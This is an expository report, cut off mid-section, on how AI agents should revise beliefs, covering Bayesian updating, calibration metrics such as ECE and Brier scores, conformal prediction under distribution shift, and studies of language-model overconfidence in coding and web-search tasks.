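# How AI agents should revise their beliefs: calibrated uncertainty, detecting a changed environment, and choosing which beliefs to give up

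## What must an agent that revises its beliefs be able to answer?

Belief revision is the change a reasoner makes to its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers and logicians study which changes are rational, and statisticians study how far data should move an estimate. Computer scientists need procedures a computer can run, because databases, robots and software agents all rely on stored information that can be wrong or out of date. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

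Suppose a coding agent calls a library function the way it always has, and the call fails. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, give three possible explanations: a typo, a flaky test (one that passes and fails at random on unchanged code), or a new version of the library with a different interface. The agent can fix a typo by correcting one character and deal with a flaky test by running it again, but a new interface probably means that every other call to the function in the project is broken too.

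The agent has to know how sure it was that the call would work. If it saw the function work thousands of times in its training data, a typo or a flaky test is a more likely explanation than if it saw the function once in an old forum post. It also has to know how much evidence a single failure provides, which is very little if the test suite fails at random one run in five. Finally, it has to know what to check. Running the call again helps distinguish a flaky test from a typo or a new version of the library. It doesn't help distinguish a typo from a new version, but printing the library's version number does.

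The agent must be able to tell whether the world has changed. If it has, the old belief was true when the agent formed it, and the repair is an update, which brings the belief into line with the new state of affairs. A belief that was false from the start needs a different kind of correction. The agent must also work out which belief is wrong. It expected success because of several beliefs at once (the function's name, its arguments, the installed version, the soundness of the test), and the failure is evidence against them as a group but doesn't show which one is wrong. Finally, the agent must decide which beliefs to keep, since one changed function is no reason to doubt the grammar of the programming language.

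### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence an agent has before a piece of evidence arrives is its prior, and the credence it has afterwards is its posterior. (Whether such numbers match how often the claims turn out true is the question of calibration.) Bayes' rule connects prior and posterior, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

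$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

Suppose the coding agent starts with credence 0.2 that the interface has changed and 0.8 that it has not, which gives prior odds of 1:4. The failed call returns an error about an unexpected argument. Suppose that error appears in 40% of calls when the interface has changed and in 5% when it has not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 8:4, or 2:1, and the agent's credence in a changed interface rises to two thirds. Rates of 4% and 0.5% would have given the same answer, because only their ratio affects the update. The answer also depends heavily on the prior odds. If they had been 1:99, the same error would have left the credence at about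 7%.

Bayes' theorem relates probabilities to one another. A further norm, conditioning, requires an agent who learns $E$ to adopt as its new credence in $H$ the credence it previously gave to $H$ on the supposition of $E$. Turning odds of 2:1 into a credence of two thirds also assumes that the two hypotheses cover every possibility. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the theorem applies to a domain that someone has already specified and interpreted, and that it does not specify where the hypotheses came from.

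When evidence comes in pieces, the likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a puzzle world where this can be calculated exactly. An agent faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. In a normal world the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works, while in a changed world the key never works and the hammer always does. If 5% of chests have changed, the prior odds of a change are 1:19. The key always fails in a changed world and fails 20% of the time in a normal one, so each failure has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of a change. After one, two and three failures, the odds of a change are 5:19, 25:19 and 125:19, which correspond to credences of 21%, 57% and 87%.

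Suppose the agent has one attempt left. If its credence that the lock has changed is $\pi$, the hammer succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is the better choice when $\pi$ exceeds $4/9$, about 0.44. So after two failures the agent should use the hammer, even though it still gives 43% credence to the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The best action depends on the payoffs of the available actions as well as on the agent's credence.

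The chest also shows that there are two kinds of uncertainty. Before the first attempt, the probability that the key will fail is 24%, of which 19 percentage points come from the chance that the lock is normal but the key jams, and 5 from the chance that the lock has changed. Statisticians call uncertainty about a random outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic. Trying the key again gives evidence about whether the lock has changed, and a single success settles it, but no number of attempts will stop a normal lock from jamming one time in five. An agent should therefore allow for retries in case the key jams, and investigate whether the lock has changed. The 24% figure alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is of each kind.

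Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on what the agent can observe. A flaky test is random to an agent that sees only "pass" and "fail". If the agent can also read the logs and find that two processes sometimes collide, much of that randomness counts as ignorance instead.

### Where an agent keeps its beliefs

Unlike a person, whose beliefs are all in one head, a language-model agent stores beliefs in at least three places. The way to change a belief depends on where it is stored.

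A language model's weights are the numerical parameters set by training. Its context window is the text it can read at one time, including instructions, conversation, error messages, and its own earlier reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a model can change through each. Training alters the weights slowly, and the changes affect every later conversation. Information in the context can shift the model's answers at once, but in a standard model it leaves no trace when the session ends. The chest experiment combined the two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted Bayesian player. The weights absorbed the prior from training, and failures of the key in the context supplied the evidence. The trained models assigned the hammer a probability of 22%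 after one failure and 56% after two, close to the ideal values of 21% and 57%.

A model's context includes its own reasoning, which makes it harder to say whose belief a given credence is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case five separate times, then sampled several probability reports from each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the reports on a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing. Copies of a model with the same weights and the same question can therefore hold noticeably different credences because they reasoned differently.

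The third place is an external belief store, a record outside the weights that the agent can read and edit. The idea is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how the robot scientist Adam, which ran yeast-genetics experiments in the 2000s, represented competing hypotheses in logic and revised the probability of each as results came in. An engineer can inspect, correct or delete one entry without touching the others, which nobody can do as cleanly with weights. But entries can become outdated. An assistant that has written down a user's address will keep using it after the user has moved.

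An agent's context and weights can also hold conflicting versions of the same belief. The coding agent may have a note in its context that the library is now at version 3, while its weights still make it more likely to use the calling pattern of version 2. Correcting the note doesn't change the weights, so the agent may return to the old pattern once the note drops out of the context.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

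Everything so far assumes that a program can have a prior and a posterior, which some philosophers deny. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a "bare-bones" model, the trained network by itself, only predicts which words are likely to follow others. It can answer "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda, but knowing that a word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about Africa. He also argued for a stricter condition, that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless the system can revise it using evidence from that world.

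Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans sometimes track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concludes instead that any implicit beliefs such a model had would be about correlations between tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) objects that debunking arguments against minds in language models tend to beg the question. The objection looks fair here, because the two sides disagree about whether training on tokens can produce beliefs about anything else.

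Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a subtler worry in *Are language models rational?*. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The states of a model trained only to predict text are only supposed to help it predict text, so a false picture of the world that improved its predictions would not be defective.

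The comparison with evolution weakens this argument somewhat, since similar reasoning would imply that human mental states are for reproductive success rather than truth. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the argument themselves, saying that when further training rewards truthful answers, truth can become part of what a model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. That would cover many of the models people use, though human raters can only reward what seems true to them. Rewarding a coding agent when its programs run ties training more closely to the facts.

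Suppose, then, that a model could have beliefs. How would anyone find them? Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look inside the network with a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's internal activations as it processes a sentence and outputs whether the network treats the sentence as true. They set four standards for calling what the probe finds belief-like, each a matter of degree:

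- *Accuracy*: on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, what the probe reads out should mostly be true.
- *Coherence*: the readings should respect logic or the probability axioms, extend to compound sentences, and survive rewording.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the representation in producing its output, so that tampering with it changes the answers in the way a changed belief would.

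Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone to show that a probe has found how a model represents truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that scored over 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had found something that merely coincided with truth on the original sentences. A probe can also pass a modest consistency check about as well by tracking "most Westerners believe this" as by tracking "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence that the models of the time did not represent truth uniformly, since the internal direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

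Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models because they thought the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the behaviour of recent models is rich enough to do so. They gave each model sixteen different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments). Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all sixteen answers by one hidden number between 0 and 1, the supposed credence, and required that the chance of taking an action rise steadily with that number. Without a restriction like this, the test would be meaningless, because a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour.

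Smolin and Wilder inferred models' credences from one kind of answer and used them to rank answers of the other kind. For the most capable models, the rankings were correct in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Weak models did much worse. Their decisions also depended on wording, and they often needed a higher credence to take an action when the prompt presented it as a bet than when it presented the same payoffs in another form. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty in language models, similarly reports that larger models' answers pass checks for consistent belief more often.

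Smolin and Wilder concede that a determined sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. But Shanahan, the source of this sceptical case, now sees less reason for it with agents. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was concerned with the proper use of the word "belief" and wasn't making a metaphysical claim. His example of the word's ordinary use is someone going to see whether a pot is full and reporting back, which a plain chatbot cannot do. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as a system gains the means to fetch web pages, run code or move a camera. A coding agent that prints the version number is doing a limited form of this kind of checking.

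*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses a deliberately modest notion of belief, examining whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. The rest of this report uses "belief" in a similarly modest sense, which also covers action and implies nothing about consciousness. An agent believes a claim to a given degree insofar as attributing that degree of belief to the agent predicts what it asserts, infers and does.

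No single output is enough to determine what an agent believes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained their chest-opening models further by reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the share the models put on the hammer rose from 56% to 77% when the key had failed twice, but fell from 22% to 10% when it had failed once. The training rewarded choices that succeeded, so the models became more decisive. Anyone who read those shares as credences would have taken the models for bad Bayesians.

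Two traditions offer rules for changing beliefs in this sense. In the Bayesian tradition, beliefs come in degrees, called credences, and the rules determine how these should change when evidence arrives. In belief-revision logic, an agent either accepts a sentence or doesn't, and the rules determine which accepted sentences it should give up when a new one contradicts them. A coding agent can use both, since it weighs explanations by degrees but must eventually write its code for one version of the library. Wu mentions that the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb connects the two by tying outright belief to a credence that is both high and stable. By that test, the agent with credence two thirds that there is a new interface does not yet believe it, because one successful rerun of the old call would make a new interface unlikely.

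## When can an agent's stated confidence be trusted?

Suppose the coding agent reports that it is 90% confident its patch works. A user could check this against the agent's record by counting how many of the patches it was 90% confident in worked. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence. A single patch can't show whether the agent is calibrated, because either result is compatible with 90% confidence.

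### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram plots how often an agent is right against how confident it was. The analyst sorts the agent's claims into bins by stated confidence, for example 80 to 90% and 90 to 100%, and plots the share of true claims in each bin. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and frequency:

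$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert f_b - c_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ claims fall into bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average stated confidence, and $f_b$ is the share of them that are true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how confidence levels are grouped into bins. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 0.6 confidence and 60% of those to which it assigns 0.8, with equal numbers of each. With bins 0.1 wide, the ECE is 0.2. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and the completion rate are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Narrow bins can make the ECE too high when there is little data. If a perfectly calibrated agent reports 0.7 on ten tasks, the share it completes will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, just by chance. An ECE of 0.1 on a hundred tasks in ten bins may therefore be due to chance alone.

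Scoring rules need no bins because each report is scored separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 on a batch of tasks and completes 70% of them. Its average score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$. Reporting 0.7 would have given it $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.

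A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true credence. An agent with credence $p$ that reports $q$ expects a Brier score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not smallest at the honest report. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, an agent with credence 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so it would do better to exaggerate its confidence.

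The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. An agent that reports 0.99 and fails gets 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. If it reports 1 and fails, its logarithmic score is infinite.

Suppose the batch contains two kinds of task, and the agent completes 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half. If it reports 0.7 for everything, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.21. If it reports 0.9 for the easy tasks and 0.5 for the hard ones, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its score improves to 0.17. Calibration is necessary for a trustworthy report but not sufficient, because a user who sees 0.7 on every task can't tell which ones to check by hand.

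The Brier score is exactly the sum of these two terms. The first is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence. The second, called refinement, is the variation in outcomes among tasks with the same stated confidence. The agent that reported 0.9 had a gap term of 0.04 and a refinement term of 0.21. Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

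Studies of AI agents usually measure the ability to tell tasks apart by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.7 leaves it unchanged as long as the order stays the same. This makes poor calibration easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given a record of outcomes, an engineer can map each stated confidence to a corrected one, but no such map can separate two tasks to which the agent gave the same number. (Neither measure captures a credence's resilience, which is how little further evidence would move it.)

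### What theory can guarantee

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns whether it rained before giving the next one. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that the forecasts obey the laws of probability and change only by conditioning. Days can be selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew before each day's weather, such as selecting every day with a forecast close to 30%. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast for the selected days and the share of them that are rainy will approach zero.

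Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each day's error has an expected value of zero whatever happened before, because otherwise the forecast would have been different. Dawid proved that such errors cannot keep accumulating in one direction, so their average shrinks to zero.

The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, and that expectation may be wrong. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent. Dawid thought the result was a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose that for years the day's highest temperature exceeds the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster considers this practically impossible beforehand, and afterwards still gives tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding the estimate. Adjusting the forecasts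 to match the record would be sensible but would break coherence.

Kadane replied that real forecasters only approximate the theory, because nobody can list in advance every event that might affect a forecast. Dawid himself said the dilemma is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, since its users never thought it infallible and can modify it when it fails. Engineers who recalibrate an AI agent from outside are in the same position as those users.

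Dawid also showed that, roughly, a Bayesian forecaster will be calibrated if it gives some credence to the true process and the data can identify that process. A simple calibration check may not reveal that these conditions have failed. Suppose a coding agent treats its tasks as independent and learns that it completes 70% of them. Its failures actually come in runs, because a broken installation spoils several tasks in a row, and it completes 85% of tasks after a success but only 35% after a failure. Its stated confidence of 0.7 is calibrated overall but far too high just after a failure. Dawid's theorem covers any set of days chosen in advance, so a better test is to check the tasks that follow a failure separately.

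Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of events, a question Dawid had left open. Dawid published the same conclusion that year. For any fixed forecasting rule, the probability of rain could depend on the forecast and always differ from it, for example by being 20% whenever the forecast is 80%. It would then rain on about 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. The argument applies to any forecaster whose next forecast can be computed in advance, Bayesian or not.

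Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, whatever sequence Nature picks. Very little randomness is needed. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) only ever randomises between two forecasts that are very close together. Suppose Nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. This strategy fails if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1% and Nature has to fix the weather before the coin lands.

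*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that calibration can no longer be guaranteed when another agent controls the event and sees the forecast before acting. AI agents often report their confidence to someone who can then affect the outcome. For example, if a supervisor gives extra help to every job with a stated confidence below 50%, some of those jobs will succeed because the agent reported low confidence and the supervisor stepped in.

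A forecaster can also guarantee calibration, whatever the weather turns out to be, without knowing any meteorology. Foster and Hart see this as a reason to doubt how much calibration is worth by itself.

### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, a designer chooses a hit rate in advance, say 90%, and the method produces ranges wide enough to contain the true answer that often. For example, an agent that predicts how long jobs will take on a server would give a range of minutes for each job, and about 90% of those ranges should contain the actual time.

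1. Record the agent's errors on past jobs that played no part in its training, say 99 of them. Each error is the distance between the predicted and the actual time.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 12 minutes.
3. For the next job, report the agent's prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

This works if the new job's error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 errors could have arrived is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the interval contains the true time. The agent doesn't have to be a good predictor, although a poor one will get very wide intervals.

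The 90% is an average over all jobs. If four fifths of the jobs are routine, the intervals could contain the truth for 98% of the routine jobs and only 58% of the rest, and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

The argument fails if the environment changes. If the owner replaces the server with a slower machine, the new errors come from a different process than the 99 old ones, so the new error is no longer equally likely to take every rank. An interval of 12 minutes either side might then contain the truth only half the time, and none of the three steps would correct this.

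Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair this by adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate that the designer wants, here 0.1, and let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the method aims for on job $t$. After each job the method sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers the target by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.005.

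The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method reports an interval that covers every possible time, which cannot miss, so the target rises again. When it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the target falls. The target therefore never strays far outside the range from 0 to 1, which is only possible if hits and misses balance. After $T$ jobs,

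$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if they aren't exchangeable. With the numbers above, the miss rate over 1,000 jobs must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%. Over 100 jobs the bound is 19 points, which is almost no constraint.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the original, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the next job or for the jobs just after the server changed, or that the intervals will be useful. Three misses in a row lower the target from 0.10 to −0.035, and for about the next seven jobs the agent reports that the job could take any amount of time. The method also requires the outcome of each job, so an agent that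 never finds out how long its jobs took cannot use it.

### What current models and agents report

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could predict to some extent which questions they would answer correctly. Recent models still have this ability, but the confidence they state tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 widely used models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones.

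In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

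Barkan and colleagues next offered each model nine work contracts, one at a time. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. They chose the contracts so that the model could do about half of them, and left earlier results in the context. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Even after repeated failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from overconfident estimates. This consistency also makes it less likely that the models' stated confidence was meaningless.

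Agents also do badly on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. Separate agents running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the code. Others saw the finished patch, and some of these were told to look for bugs before estimating. None could run the tests.

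| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence, given the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, given the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score, given the patch | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, told to find bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

An agent that answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every entry in the table. Seeing the patch didn't help the agents tell good attempts from bad ones, and may have hurt. All three models did worse with the patch, but with 100 tasks the difference isn't statistically significant for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, an agent that hadn't seen the patch put the chance of success at 45% because it doubted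 that anyone could guess the right setting name without documentation. The agent that saw the patch put it at 82%, but the patch failed.

The instruction to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for different reasons. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad patches, so the instruction lowered confidence without helping the reviewer tell them apart. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, calibrated far better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30, but an AUROC of 0.58 means the rescaled confidence can hardly distinguish good patches from bad ones. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for the bad patches, which suggests that the reviewers had found some real faults, although these differences were not significant.

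A second opinion from another model didn't reliably help. Before the attempts, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right.

The two studies can't show how much of the agents' overconfidence comes from the number of steps and how much from the difficulty of the tasks. The agents solved only 22 to 35% of these tasks, and models are most overconfident on hard questions even when those take a single step. A test suite that rejects some correct patches also makes agents look more overconfident than they are.

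### Confidence in the middle of a task

An agent that noticed partway through a task that it was failing could stop early or ask for help. Barkan and colleagues had ten models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

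Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. When they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. This trend was no more useful, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge the record so far. That may explain the opposite trends, though the models and tasks also differed.

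Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied tasks in which an agent searches the web for a hard-to-find answer. They ran five open-weight models on three sets of questions, with eight attempts at each question, and recorded a confidence score at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the actual success rate was 31%. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 at that point and still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. By then average confidence had fallen to 65%, still much too high.

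One proposed explanation for why early confidence is a poor predictor of success is that agents keep changing direction. One agent was asked to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for the laureate's school, and then for both together. Its early confidence was about a search it later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included a change of direction like this. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change, but the correlation rose steadily afterwards.

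On command-line tasks, where actions change files and make it harder to start over, the agents changed direction less often. Their confidence was also more informative halfway through, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78.

An agent's confidence seems to deserve more trust when the agent has had a chance to check its work. The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for finished patches. One likely reason is that the research agents could look for evidence on whether their answer fitted the question, and the command-line agents saw the output of their commands, while the patch reviewers could only read code.

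Gathering more evidence can also make agents overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that this happens systematically with tools such as web search, which return noisy information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compared, and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. It recommends using agents' confidence for ranking, and recalibrating it before treating it as a probability.

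Li and colleagues tested ways to use this ranking. One procedure let the agent finish, then restarted the task whenever its final confidence was below 90% and told it that its earlier answer was probably wrong. Another made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during the run. For the same number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models on all three sets of questions.

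### How training affects confidence

Pretraining scores a language model's next-token predictions with the logarithmic rule, a proper scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. But these are probabilities of the next token, not of a statement being true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can match the statistics of error-free text and still produce false statements. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, because it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

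Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place. If a wrong answer lost three points, for instance, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which attributes hallucinations to both next-word prediction and grading by accuracy.

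This explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. A model could guess a birthday, add that it is only 5% sure, and still get the point if it was right. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may be part of the reason. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tested it on a competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers, and varied less from question to question. Rewards for success had also made the chest-opening models more decisive than their evidence justified.

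An obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer, and give it the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model does best by reporting $c = p$, and then earns $p^2$, so it still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

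The logarithmic score would not work here, even though it is proper. Suppose the best available answer has a 34% chance of being right. If the logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, a model that gives this answer and reports 34% confidence gets an average reward of about −0.30. It would get a reward of 0 by deliberately giving an impossible answer and reporting zero confidence. In a toy task by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time, with perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

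Even with a good reward, a model may struggle to learn calibrated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual training procedure, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If every sampled response states 95% confidence, comparing them cannot show whether 40% would have been better. Training for calibration may also reduce accuracy. The existing methods that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compared improved calibration but produced fewer correct answers.

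Another approach is to reward the model for answering "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

For agents, confidence in completing the whole task is usually what matters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step, and scored that confidence against the final outcome. In three simulated environments, including household tasks and online shopping, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from the agent recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its stated confidence could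 therefore help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run.

All of these methods learn from past outcomes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the calibration reward guarantees honest confidence only on average over the training distribution, and only if training finds the best possible policy. A coding agent that learned how often its calls to version 2 of a library succeed may be well calibrated until the project moves to version 3.

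## How far should new evidence move a belief?

Even a well-calibrated agent needs a rule for changing its credences when something unexpected happens. When the coding agent saw the error message, conditioning required it to raise its credence in a changed interface from 0.2 to two thirds. But someone could accept every number in that example and still ask why the agent shouldn't stop at one half.

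The laws of probability don't determine how far new evidence should move a belief. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that Bayes' theorem only relates credences an agent holds at the same time. If the coding agent sees the error and adopts a credence of 0.5, its old credences obey the axioms of probability, and its new ones can too. Any argument for conditioning therefore has to show why the agent's earlier credences should constrain its later ones.

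### The betting argument
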